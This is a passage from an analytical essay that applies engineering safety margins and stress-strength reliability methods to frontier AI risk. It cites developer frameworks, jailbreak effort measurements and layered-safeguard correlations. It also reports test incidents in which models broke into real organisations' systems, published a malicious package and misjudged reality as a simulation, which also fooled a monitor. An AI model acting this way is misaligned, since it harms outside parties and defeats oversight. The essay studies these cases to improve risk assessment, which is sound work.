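- The safeguards may not work, because somebody gets around them, switches them off or subverts them.

These overlap considerably with Hansson's five sources of failure. The examples don't include unknown ways of failing, although the wording is broad enough to cover them.

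Measure 3.4 of the code requires developers to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, but they can do so in words rather than numbers, such as "moderate" for a risk or "unlikely" for a probability. The margin matters more when the estimate is this rough, but its size is also harder to define. The code requires only that the margin be "appropriate". One workable rule would be to treat every risk as one grade worse than the estimate.

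Measure 7.2 makes it harder for a developer to claim a margin without having one. Before putting a model on the market, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision, details the margins and describes the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate the justification. For its most capable models, it usually has to update the report at least every six months. The public might never learn the details, because the code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where necessary.

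METR, which evaluates frontier models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) as a template for developers who want to follow the code. The template repeats the three areas of uncertainty almost word for word and gives no number for the margin. It does mention one possible limit on a developer's overall risk, which is no more than a 10% chance per year that a model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. A probability target makes sense here because probabilities from different risks can be added up, whereas it isn't clear what the sum of several margins would mean.

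### Buffers in developers' frameworks

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google also sets an alert threshold "marginally earlier" than each level and calls the gap a safety buffer. The buffer is meant to keep a model from reaching the critical level before Google's next full assessment. Its size should therefore be at least the progress that Google expects between assessments, plus an allowance for errors in the tests. But the framework doesn't give the size of any buffer.

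Google can also move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the company judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This may be sensible when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets the company that wants to release the model decide whether to add a new buffer after the first is used up. Google may change the thresholds or test more often if faster progress makes the buffer too small.

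An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy included a safety margin called a "6x scaling buffer", according to the company's log of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). A model that passed its tests was supposed to stay below the dangerous level even after a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, the company reported that its tests in one domain hadn't been explicitly designed to establish this buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict buffers with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later. Some of the tests had also left out basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as letting it try several times and keeping the best answer.

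Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that their models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely. The recommendations include some numerical thresholds, such as AI progress at twice its earlier rate, but no numerical margin below them. Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. It also admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment.

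Other people could check whether the old sixfold buffer was large enough, but they can't do this for a buffer described only as "appropriate". In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress, effective scale, which combines computing power with better algorithms, grows 81-fold in a year instead of the normal 9-fold. If the old buffer were measured in the same units, it would last almost ten months at the normal rate and about five months at the doubled rate. Anthropic extended the interval between its evaluations from three months to six in October 2024, so the buffer would cover the new interval at the normal rate but not at the doubled one.

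Developers' risk analysis is still weak. In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave the median developer 17% for risk analysis and evaluation. A framework that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached only 39% in this area, compared with 75% for risk governance. Weak analysis is a reason to want a large margin, but it also gives developers little basis for choosing its size.

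### Arbitrary, wasteful or too small

Critics can fairly call margins arbitrary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) quotes an admission in Anthropic's previous policy that the company was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for dangerous capabilities. A margin below an arbitrary threshold is at least as arbitrary as the threshold. Engineers in older industries can often look up an accepted value in a technical standard. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is not possible for general-purpose AI, and that deciding what is acceptable requires moral as well as technical judgement. Probability targets are not much less arbitrary, since somebody has to choose 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 100,000, but the meaning of that choice is at least clear,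 which is often not true of a margin.

Margins can also be wasteful. Toxicologists who divide the dose found safe in animals by 10 for differences between species, and by another 10 for sensitive people, may ban a harmless dose of a useful drug. An AI developer that adds a margin for every uncertainty might hold back a model that would have helped with medical research, without making anybody safer. Hansson would presumably reply that waste is acceptable when the alternative might be a disaster. That is reasonable for the worst risks, but much less so for a model that could at most cause a few bad software outages.

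A margin that is too small worries me-too critics and supporters alike, because nobody may notice until something goes wrong.

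## The case for margins calibrated to a probability target

In structural engineering, a committee chooses an acceptable failure probability and works out which margins would roughly achieve it, so designers don't have to calculate probabilities themselves. The AI equivalent would be to convert an acceptable probability of catastrophe into limits on test scores.

Modern building codes use partial factors, which are separate safety factors for different loads and materials. A guideline from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2024) describes how the design of foundations and slopes moved from overall safety factors to partial factors. *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes* (Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen, 2023) lists the usual values in the Eurocodes, the European standards for structural design. Engineers multiply permanent loads, such as a building's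 own weight, by 1.35, and variable loads, such as wind and snow, by 1.5. They divide the strength of concrete by 1.5 but that of reinforcing steel by only 1.15, because steel is more consistent.

### One load and one strength

*Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) gives a simple way to derive partial factors. Suppose the largest load on a cable in 50 years averages 20 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 20% of the mean. The strength of this type of cable has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, and both distributions are normal. A committee has to decide how strong the cable should be.

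1. The committee chooses a target for the reliability index, β. The Eurocodes use 3.8 over 50 years for ordinary buildings.
2. It sets a design load, which is deliberately high. *BS EN 1990:2002+A1:2005* (2002), the British edition of the Eurocode on the basis of structural design, allows 0.7 × 3.8 = 2.66 standard deviations above the mean. That gives 30.6 kilonewtons, which the real load has a 0.4% chance of exceeding.
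3. It sets a design strength, which is deliberately low, at 0.8 × 3.8 = 3.04 standard deviations below the mean. That is 69.6% of the mean strength, and about 1 cable in 850 is weaker.
4. It compares these with the characteristic values, which are the standard figures that engineers look up. For the load, this is often just the mean. For the strength, it is usually the value that 95% of cables exceed, here 83.6% of the mean. The load factor is therefore 30.6/20 = 1.53, and the strength factor is 83.6/69.6 = 1.20.

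In general, if $v_X$ and $v_Y$ are the coefficients of variation of load and strength, the factors are

$$\gamma_X = 1 + 0.7\,\beta\,v_X, \qquad \gamma_Y = \frac{1 - 1.64\,v_Y}{1 - 0.8\,\beta\,v_Y}$$

An engineer only has to check that the cable's characteristic strength, divided by 1.20, is at least 1.53 times the characteristic load. The weakest cable type that passes has a mean strength of 44 kilonewtons. Its β is 4.04, slightly above the target, because 0.7 and 0.8 are cautious round numbers. The exact values for this cable would be 0.67 and 0.74, but a committee can use the round ones for a wide range of structures.

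### Choosing the target

A β of 3.8 over 50 years corresponds to a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000. *BS EN 1990* also gives the target as 4.7 over one year, which is nearly equivalent despite the higher number, since a risk of 1.3 in a million per year adds up to 6.5 in 100,000 over 50 years. The 50-year target falls to 3.3 for buildings like greenhouses and rises to 4.3 for those like grandstands, where a collapse could kill many people. Engineers can allow for the higher target by multiplying the load factors by 1.1, but the standard normally favours other measures, such as having a separate organisation check the design.

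The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an expert group founded in 1972, publishes a model code for engineers who want to calculate failure probabilities directly. The yearly targets in JCSS's *Target Reliability* depend on both the consequences of failure and the cost of making a structure safer.

| Cost of extra safety | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
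|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1 million) |

The middle cell is the most common case and includes homes and offices. Its failure probability is almost eight times the Eurocode's for the same kind of building. *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors* (Formichi, Landi and Croce, 2025) reports that target levels for the next Eurocodes were still under discussion.

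AI catastrophes would exceed the highest consequence class in this table. JCSS classifies consequences by the ratio of total cost (construction plus failure) to construction cost, and its highest class, "Large", covers ratios between 5 and 10. If a model cost $5 billion to develop and could cause $200 billion of damage, the ratio would be 41. For ratios above 10 where the absolute loss is also large, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis and warns that the right decision may be not to build at all.

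JCSS also recommends a lower reliability target when loads or strengths are very uncertain, as with earthquakes, because high reliability would then be prohibitively expensive. That makes sense for a town already built on a fault line, but it would be a bad rule for AI developers. They can wait for better data, and the rule would let them accept more risk the less they knew about their models.

### Uneven results from the same factors

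A committee wants a few factors that work for many structures, which makes reliability uneven. Suppose engineers use the same two factors for a cable whose load has a standard deviation of 40% of its mean instead of 20%. Its β is only 2.6, so about 1 in 230 such cables would fail. If the standard deviation is 5% of the mean, β is 5.3 and about 5 in 100 million would fail. A separate load factor of 2.06 would make the first cable reliable enough, but every extra factor makes the code harder to use.

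Köhler and colleagues measured this unevenness in the Eurocodes. They calculated β for structures that only just met the code in 810 design situations, covering steel, concrete, timber and other materials under various loads. Each country can choose among three rules for combining loads. The rule with the highest average β gave 3.74, very close to the target of 3.8, but individual values ranged from 2.4 to 4.5. These correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 300,000 over 50 years.

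They then recalculated the load factors to bring every situation as close as possible to the target, giving more weight to common types of structure. The factor for permanent loads fell from 1.35 to 1.19. Separate factors replaced the single factor of 1.5 for variable loads, with 1.60 for imposed loads such as people and furniture, 1.94 for wind and 2.35 for snow. These changes nearly halved the standard deviation of β, from 0.46 to 0.24. The existing code makes some buildings stronger than they need to be and others weaker than intended, and two more factors would correct much of this.

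### Why engineers call these probabilities nominal

If 1 in 120 structural members of a common type failed within 50 years, people would probably have noticed by now. Köhler and colleagues say that nobody has reported higher failure rates in the roughly 20 years that engineers have used the Eurocodes. They also warn that the absolute values of β depend on their assumptions. *Lifetime and annual structural reliability implicitly required by the Eurocodes* (2025), using its own assumptions, found that average reliability was generally above the target, but with a large scatter and some designs below it.

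Engineers call such failure probabilities nominal, or notional, and *BS EN 1990* describes them as values for calibrating codes and comparing structures. They can differ from real failure rates partly because the calculations leave out human error, which strongly affects how many structures fail.

Another reason is that the failure probability depends on the type of distribution. If load and strength are normal, the cable with a mean strength of 44 kilonewtons has a failure probability of 2.7 in 100,000, which meets the target of 7 in 100,000. If both are lognormal (a skewed distribution that never goes below zero) with the same means and standard deviations, the probability is about 14.5 in 100,000, which exceeds the target.

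JCSS's *Annex D: Bayesian Interpretation of Probabilities* explains that settling which distribution type is right would take an unrealistic amount of data, so the model code standardises the types. Under JCSS's *Reliability*, an engineer who wants to use a different type must test it against a suitable set of observations. The calculated failure probabilities may not match actual failure rates, but they are still useful for comparing designs because they are calculated on the same basis.

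### Ditlevsen and the Bayesian reply

Ditlevsen (1997), in *Structural reliability codes for probabilistic design*, pointed out that designs equally reliable under one probabilistic code format are not equally reliable under another. Two formats can be about equally justifiable and still imply failure costs that differ by several orders of magnitude.

The implied cost comes from assuming that a design that just meets the target is the best compromise between construction cost and the expected cost of collapse. Suppose the last $10,000 of steel in such a building halves its failure probability. If that probability falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 under one format, the steel is worth buying only if a collapse would cost at least $200 million. If it falls from 1 in a million to 1 in 2 million under another format, a collapse would have to cost at least $20 billion to justify the same steel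 in the same building. Ditlevsen's solution was to choose one format as the standard, guided by prudence, and to specify formal costs of failure to go with it.

JCSS prefers a Bayesian interpretation of failure probabilities in structural design, in which a probability expresses how strongly informed people believe that something will happen. It considers treating these probabilities as observed frequencies "out of the question" because there is too little data. Treating them as meaningless steps in a procedure would be consistent, but engineers could not then update them with new data or use them in cost calculations. JCSS claims only that Bayesian probabilities will be right on average over many decisions, provided that the judgements behind them are not systematically too optimistic or pessimistic.

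The Bayesian interpretation is a good reply to people who want to return to traditional safety factors because data is scarce. As JCSS notes, data is just as scarce for whoever chooses the safety factor, and a probability at least makes the judgement explicit. It is a weaker reply to Ditlevsen, because two groups of experts could honestly assign probabilities that differ by a factor of 100, and the interpretation doesn't determine which probability should go in the code. JCSS deals with this in practice by standardising, much as Ditlevsen wanted.

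Elishakoff thinks that reliability and safety factors can "peacefully coexist" as long as the factors follow from the reliability. He suggests starting from a safety factor that engineers already accept. In his example of stress with a standard deviation of 5% of its mean, a factor of 1.3 gives a β of 6. If engineers accept that factor, they can keep the same β for another kind of failure, where the stress has a standard deviation of 10% of its mean, by using a factor of 1.6. They can do this without believing that the part will really fail once in a billion times, as long as they agree that the two kinds of failure should be about equally unlikely.

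### Risk thresholds behind capability thresholds

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose something similar for AI. A developer would first define a risk threshold, the greatest probability and severity of harm it will accept. It would then build risk models, which trace the paths from an AI system's abilities to the harm, and use them to find the level of ability at which the risk would become unacceptable without further safeguards. That level would become a capability threshold. The developer would rely mainly on capability thresholds when making decisions, because it can test abilities much more reliably than it can estimate risks.

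Suppose the risk threshold is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that a model makes the difference in a successful biological attack, and that ten groups a year would seriously attempt one with its help. The model can then add at most 1 in 100,000 to each group's chance of success. If experts think a model adds that much when it scores 60% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the capability threshold is a score of 60%.

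The developer could then add something like partial factors. There might be twice as many groups as expected, which would halve the acceptable addition per group, and experts might associate the halved figure with a score of 50%. Testers might also underestimate the model's best performance by ten percentage points, which would bring the limit down to 40%. The staff who run the test only need to know the 40% limit, but anyone who thinks it is too strict or too lax can see which assumption to argue about. If testing improved, the developer could justify a smaller allowance for underestimation.

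Koessler and colleagues are more cautious than this example. They write that risk thresholds should currently "inform, but not determine" where a developer sets its capability thresholds, and that expert judgement and principles of safe design should count as well. A company could keep a capability threshold that seems to allow too much risk if the model's abilities are very beneficial or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. They would also let risk estimates inform release decisions directly, for example by requiring a company to notify its board or a regulator when an estimate exceeds the risk threshold.

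This caution is reasonable while the estimates are so poor, but it gives up much of what makes a building code useful. A builder who doubts how the committee calculated the partial factor for snow must still apply it, but an AI company would set its own threshold and decide whether to trust the estimate. Koessler and colleagues recognise that companies would have an incentive to produce low estimates. They suggest that regulators check the estimates, and consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to define risk thresholds.

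Developers have mostly adopted the last part of this proposal, capability thresholds, without the first, a risk threshold. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all use capability thresholds, but none of the twelve developers in the December 2025 evaluation clearly stated how much risk it would accept. Like an uncalibrated partial factor, a capability threshold set without a risk threshold might be about right, but there is no way to tell.

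### What could replace building experience?

*BS EN 1990* describes two ways of setting the partial factors in the Eurocodes, from long building experience or from statistical data, and identifies experience as the leading principle for most of them. *Reliability-based calibration of design code formulas* (Slobbe, 2022) notes that researchers have calibrated codes to reliability targets since the 1970s, but that this still isn't general practice in the Eurocode committees for particular materials. Ditlevsen thought existing practice was the only practicable and politically reasonable source for a target.

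When a target is calibrated to existing practice, many errors cancel out. Suppose the standard distributions understate every failure probability by a factor of ten. An engineer who uses them to derive a target from old buildings that people consider safe will get one that is ten times too strict. New buildings that meet this target will be about as strong as the old ones, so the error does little harm. But if somebody chooses a target of 1 in 10,000 for AI on moral grounds, and the risk model makes the same error, a system that just meets the target has a real risk of 1 in 1,000.

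A developer could use existing AI models in place of old buildings, by estimating the risk from a widely used model that has caused no catastrophe and requiring its next model to do no worse on the same calculation. But a few years without a catastrophe are little evidence that the yearly risk is as low as 1 in 10,000. Older models may also have been safe only because they weren't capable enough to do much damage, in which case their record is little guide to the safety of more capable ones.

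Existing practice in AI also changes quickly, and not always toward safety. Koessler and colleagues give a related warning that if companies measure a model's risk against a baseline that includes competitors' models, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

Other industries could supply a target, but their targets vary widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year. Even if everyone agreed on a target, experience with bridges or aircraft wouldn't show how a score on a biology test relates to the risk of an attack.

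Even a well-calibrated building code leaves out some of what matters most for AI. Vrouwenvelder sets aside vandalism and terrorism as "extremely difficult to model", since the attacker is usually trying to produce a load greater than the strength. Many of the worst AI scenarios involve such attackers. The Bayesian claim that probabilities will be right on average is also less reassuring for AI. Engineers design a huge number of buildings, so overestimates for some can offset underestimates for others. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a single bad underestimate could lead to catastrophe.

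Data on smaller failures is probably the most promising substitute for data on catastrophes. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm, which are much more common. If developers recorded how often people got past a safeguard and how far they got, they could at least calibrate the margins for that safeguard to observed failures. They could also agree on standard assumptions for their risk models, as JCSS did for structures. The resulting probabilities would still be nominal, but a regulator could use them to compare one company's AI model with another's.

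## Whether an AI deployment has a measurable stress and strength

An engineer can subtract the load on a cable from its strength because both are measured in kilonewtons. AI researchers can use effort in a similar way for misuse, where people use a model to do harm. They can measure how much effort it takes to get past a safeguard, although they know little about how much effort real attackers would make. For misaligned action, where a model does something harmful that nobody wanted, they can measure how often it happens in a given test, but they have no scale for how strongly a situation prompts it.

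### Misuse

A computer system that nobody attacks can run for years without a security breach, so its time in use is a poor measure of its security. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst et al., 1993) therefore suggests measuring security by the attacker's effort instead. The stress is then the effort an attacker makes, and the strength is the effort a breach requires.

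Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, do something very similar for an AI assistant, with effort measured in time. Experts estimate how long novice attackers would be willing to spend on an attempt, which gives a probability density $f_T(t)$. The developer estimates $p(t)$, the probability that an attempt succeeds after time $t$. To allow for the safeguards, it adds the time that a red team (people paid to attack the model) needed to get past them. With $a$ attempts per year and damage $D$ per success, the expected damage per year is

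$$aD\int_0^\infty p(t)\,f_T(t)\,dt$$

The integral is the stress-strength formula in other words, since $p(t)$ is the probability that an attack requires no more than $t$ hours.

Suppose the time attackers are willing to spend is exponentially distributed with a mean of 100 hours, and an attack takes 400 hours with help from an unprotected model. About 1.8% of attempts would last long enough to succeed. Safeguards that added 300 hours would cut this to 0.09%, but adding six hours would cut it only to 1.7%.

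The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that a red team at Britain's AI Security Institute took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot, so six hours is a realistic figure for experts. A novice would presumably need much longer. Clymer and colleagues want the red team to be more skilled than the attackers, so that any error is on the safe side, but this could make a useful safeguard look almost worthless.

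Strength also varies with what the attacker wants. According to *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, testers needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on a narrow set of biological requests, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), also from FAR.AI, measures strength in money instead, by estimating what it would cost to get past a model's safeguards reliably. The estimates for four leading models differed more than a hundredfold. For two of them, the testers found no method that worked on every request for less than about $14,000, so that figure is only a lower limit on their strength.

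Hours of an attacker's effort can't be converted into dollars at a fixed rate. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* counts education, skill, experience, resources, computer time and working hours as parts of that effort. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of a bribe, which can be a great effort but take no time. Hours are a reasonable unit for a narrow group of attackers, and Clymer and colleagues restrict their model to novices with less than $30,000. But only the strength in their model comes from tests, while the stress comes from surveys of experts, and they describe the whole calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

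### Misaligned action

The best data on misaligned action comes from accidents. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents during cybersecurity tests. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and the models broke into real organisations' systems. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. It then used login details leaked by one of those systems to enter a security company's database.

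Anthropic's researchers replayed the records of three incidents from just before a harmful act, changed some of the conditions, and counted how often the model carried on, which is a little like testing a part under different loads. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the last thing it read was a reminder of which systems were in scope, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as its fictional target's. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to how often the model engaged with the company's systems, but a notice forbidding access reduced the rate from 69% to 23%.

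These experiments measure how often a model fails in a particular situation, but they don't put the situations on a common scale. A load of 30 kilonewtons is heavier than one of 20 for every cable, whereas Anthropic's replays of two incidents with different models suggest that which situation is more tempting depends on the model. The figures are approximate and show how often each model declined to take the next harmful step.

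| Model | Mythos 5 incident | Internal research model incident |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 23% | 38% |
| Opus 5 | 100% | Near 0% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 85% | 75% |

The second situation was far harder for Opus 5 to resist than the first, but slightly easier for Mythos 5. The comparison is imperfect because each replay covered a single turn, and Mythos 5 was continuing its own work in the first column, which may have made it less likely to stop. But if the pattern holds, no single number could represent the stress of a situation or the strength of a model. A developer would need a separate failure rate for every kind of situation, including kinds it hasn't thought of.

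### Attackers respond to safeguards

The basic formula assumes that stress and strength are independent. Attackers can look at a safeguard first and then decide how hard to try. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses this as a game in which the defender moves first. The defender finds flaws at a rate $m$ and repairs them at a rate $\mu$, while the attacker tries to find a flaw before the defender does. The attacker's best level of effort is

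$$a^* = \frac{1}{r}\left(\sqrt{\frac{\theta m}{\mu}} - m\right), \qquad \theta = \frac{vr}{c_A}$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $v$ is the value of a successful attack to the attacker, $r$ is how productive the attacker's search is, and $c_A$ is the cost of effort. The attacker gives up once $m\mu$ reaches $\theta$.

Suppose $r$ and $\mu$ are both 1 and $\theta$ is 16. The last column shows what an analyst would predict by assuming the attacker's effort stays at 3.

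| Defender's discovery rate | Attacker's best effort | Chance the attacker is first | Prediction with fixed effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 43% |
| 9 | 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 16 | 0 | 0% | 16% |

An analyst who assumes that stress and strength are independent would be too optimistic about a modest improvement in strength, because it makes the attacker try harder, and too pessimistic about a large one, because it makes the attacker give up. The assumption therefore sometimes errs on the side of caution, but the direction of the error depends on how much the developer improves strength.

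Attackers can also choose between models. If one model costs a hundred times less to break than another, most attackers will probably choose it. Stress and strength are then negatively correlated across models, which is the dangerous direction, as it was for the cables.

An analyst can allow for some of this. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) assumes that attackers know the defence, and models several types of attacker with different aims, each responding optimally. In the example above, the analyst would put a probability distribution on $\theta$ instead of on effort. The calculation then works again, but somebody has to estimate what attackers want and what attacks cost them, and it still can't cover attacks nobody has invented. Littlewood and colleagues point out that attackers learn and drop methods that have stopped working, so the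 distribution of attacks is never fixed.

### Past data may describe a different system

UKTN (2025) reports that the time the AI Security Institute needed to find a way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between tests, roughly a 40-fold improvement. A strength measured on an earlier model may therefore be wrong by a factor of 40 for a later one. Strength can also fall. If somebody published a trick that cut the time needed to get past the safeguards in the earlier example from 300 hours to one, the success rate would rise from 0.09% back to 1.8%, with no change to the model. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that a model's capabilities depend partly on its tools and on how people prompt it, so the same model can become more dangerous when somebody connects it to new tools.

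Clymer and colleagues deal with this by having the red team keep working after release. They also simulate a trick that suddenly appears and defeats the safeguards completely. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to pass the acceptable level, because attackers need time to finish their projects. A developer that always responds within a month would be fast enough, except against an attack that takes only a few days, a case they leave open. Feakins and colleagues think a safety case should be maintained until the system is retired, as is normal for military equipment.

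A good record in use is reassuring only if somebody has looked hard for failures. In March 2026, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low. It added that it would have been less confident if the model hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. An early version of the model had broken into outside systems during a test in January, but Anthropic didn't discover this until August. The incident doesn't contradict METR, which was talking about public use, but it shows that even the company running a test can miss a serious failure for months.

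### Tests and deployment

Anthropic's first report, in July, described three incidents in 141,006 test runs. One incident involved four runs, so six runs went wrong, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic later built a simulation to reproduce the conditions of the incidents. In it, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33%, and Opus 5 in 31%.

None of these figures is the failure probability in ordinary use. The first covers several models and many tasks that may have offered little temptation. The others come from a simulation in which an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. To convert 82% into a probability for deployment, a developer would have to multiply it by how often similar conditions occur there, such as an impossible task combined with unclear permission. Mythos 5 would do something severely harmful in about 0.8 tasks per million if those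 conditions occur in one task in a million, and in 82 per million if they occur in one in 10,000. Anthropic says it doesn't know how often they occur.

Another problem with the simulation is that its models acted harmfully only when they thought, correctly, that the situation was fake in some way, so it is hard to tell what they would do in a real one. In the original incident, Mythos 5 thought the situation was fake despite plenty of evidence that it was real. Separate copies of the model, shown the results of its actions one at a time, judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly recognised only about 1% as such. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards carrying on with its task.

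Anthropic's pre-release tests did not reveal misalignment this severe, partly because the company had never run a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signals about whether it was real and no solution within the permitted scope. It has since added one. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes another incident, in which AI agents with internet access acted against real people during the institute's own tests, and presents it as one of several across the sector.

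### Layered safeguards

Developers usually put several safeguards around a model, hoping one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that if ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, the probability that all ten fail together is one in 10 billion. If they always fail together, the probability is one in ten.

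Even a small overlap between the layers' failures removes most of the benefit. Suppose 1% of each layer's failures come from a single cause that disables all ten. All ten layers then fail together with probability at least 0.1 × 0.01, or one in a thousand, which is ten million times the figure for independent layers. Four layers would be almost as reliable as ten, with a failure probability of about 1.1 in a thousand.

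Layers can also fail together because they face the same attacker. Suppose one attacker in 20 is an expert who gets past each layer 90% of the time, while the others get past each layer about 6% of the time. Each layer still fails about one time in ten on average. But even if the layers fail independently for any particular attacker, an expert gets past all ten 35% of the time, so the overall failure probability is about 1.7%.

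For two layers with failure probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the probability that both fail on the same input is

$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between their failures. If each fails 10% of the time, both fail 1% of the time when $\rho$ is zero and 5.5% of the time when it is 0.5.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, looked for such correlations among seven safeguards around two older, openly available models, using 100 harmful requests. They first attacked one model twice without safeguards. The two attacks succeeded on much the same requests, with a correlation of 0.62. They then attacked each safeguard separately, and none of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation distinguishable from 0.62. The study therefore found no evidence that different kinds of safeguard protected against different requests. Much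 of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, similar to the example of the expert attacker.

The experiment also showed how hard it is to assign a safeguard a single strength. The best of the seven safeguards let one kind of attack succeed on 3% of requests and another on 19%, although the second attacker had only a thirtieth of the first's budget. On the better-protected of the two models, too few attacks succeeded for a precise comparison. This limitation is serious because developers of frontier models most need to know about safeguards that rarely fail.

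In the incident, Mythos 5's own restraint and one of Anthropic's monitors failed from a shared cause, the model's mistaken claim that it was in a simulation. The monitor reads a model's reasoning and actions after the fact and looks for dangerous behaviour. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the claim too. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. Other safeguards, including the filters on Anthropic's released models, would have blocked the attack.

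Training methods may also share causes of failure. Dung and Mai checked seven techniques for making models behave as intended against seven conditions under which they might fail. Training on human ratings, training on another AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model were all cheap techniques that shared almost all of their weaknesses. All three could fail if a model learned early on to pretend to be well behaved. Two other techniques complemented each other better. One has AI systems argue opposing sides in front of a human judge, and the other adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai's analysis, which they describe as exploratory, rests on argument rather than measurement, so it can suggest which combinations to test but can't supply a value for $\rho$.

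### Wind and earthquakes

Engineers can't predict the worst storm or earthquake of the next 50 years either, but they still design buildings to withstand them. A supporter of stress-strength interference could reasonably ask why AI should have to meet a higher standard.

Littlewood and colleagues have some sympathy with this. They accept that attackers are malicious and nature is not, but say the experience is much the same for a system's owner, who faces something nobody had thought of. They suggest that nature might even produce the bigger surprises, because people share much of their culture with their attackers. They conclude that probability is still the right tool, but that the details need care.

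The reply works best for harm that nobody is trying to cause. A misconfigured test or an impossible task is a bit like bad weather, since it occurs whether or not a particular model is vulnerable to it. A developer could record how often such conditions arise and how the model responds. The reply also works fairly well for many unsophisticated attackers who all try the same few well-known tricks, until the tricks change.

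Stress-strength interference works badly when the stress comes from a skilled attacker. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can look for the weakest target and tell others how to defeat it. Engineers also have long records of wind speeds in agreed units, and building a stronger roof doesn't change the wind. AI developers have no comparable record for the worst kinds of misuse, and part of what they would need to record depends on their own safeguards.

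### What data would settle the question

For misuse, developers would need to know how much time and money real attackers spend before they succeed or give up. Account records could show some of this, though not the work attackers do elsewhere. Comparing attempts before and after a change to the safeguards would show how much attackers' effort depends on the strength of the safeguards. Giving novices and experts the same harmless test tasks would help convert red-team hours into novice hours.

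For misaligned action, the most useful figure would be how often the conditions behind the 2026 incidents arise in ordinary use. Researchers could also test many models in the same situations. If most models failed most often in the same situations, a scale of stress would be possible. If the ranking of situations by difficulty differed between models, as it did in Anthropic's replays, developers should abandon a single scale and estimate failure rates separately for each kind of situation.

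A developer using layered safeguards could run every layer on every input, even after one has blocked it, and record which layers fail together. The developer would have to use attacks aimed at the whole system, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that combining separate measurements overstated the strength of a set of safeguards in every case where the data was good enough to tell.

The best test of the approach would be to predict how often a new model's safeguards will fail in a minor, fairly common way, and then count the failures after release. If the predictions were usually within a factor of two or three, even after the safeguards changed, stress and strength would be measurable well enough for failures of that kind. If they were often off by a factor of 100, there would be little reason to trust the method for a catastrophe.

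## How many observations a small failure probability requires

Developers can estimate a failure probability by counting failures, or by fitting curves to measurements of stress and strength and calculating how often stress would exceed strength. Counting requires no theory of why a safeguard fails, but it takes an enormous number of trials when the probability is small. Curve fitting can produce an estimate from as few as twenty measurements, but the estimate depends mainly on parts of the curves that lie beyond the measurements.

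### The rule of three

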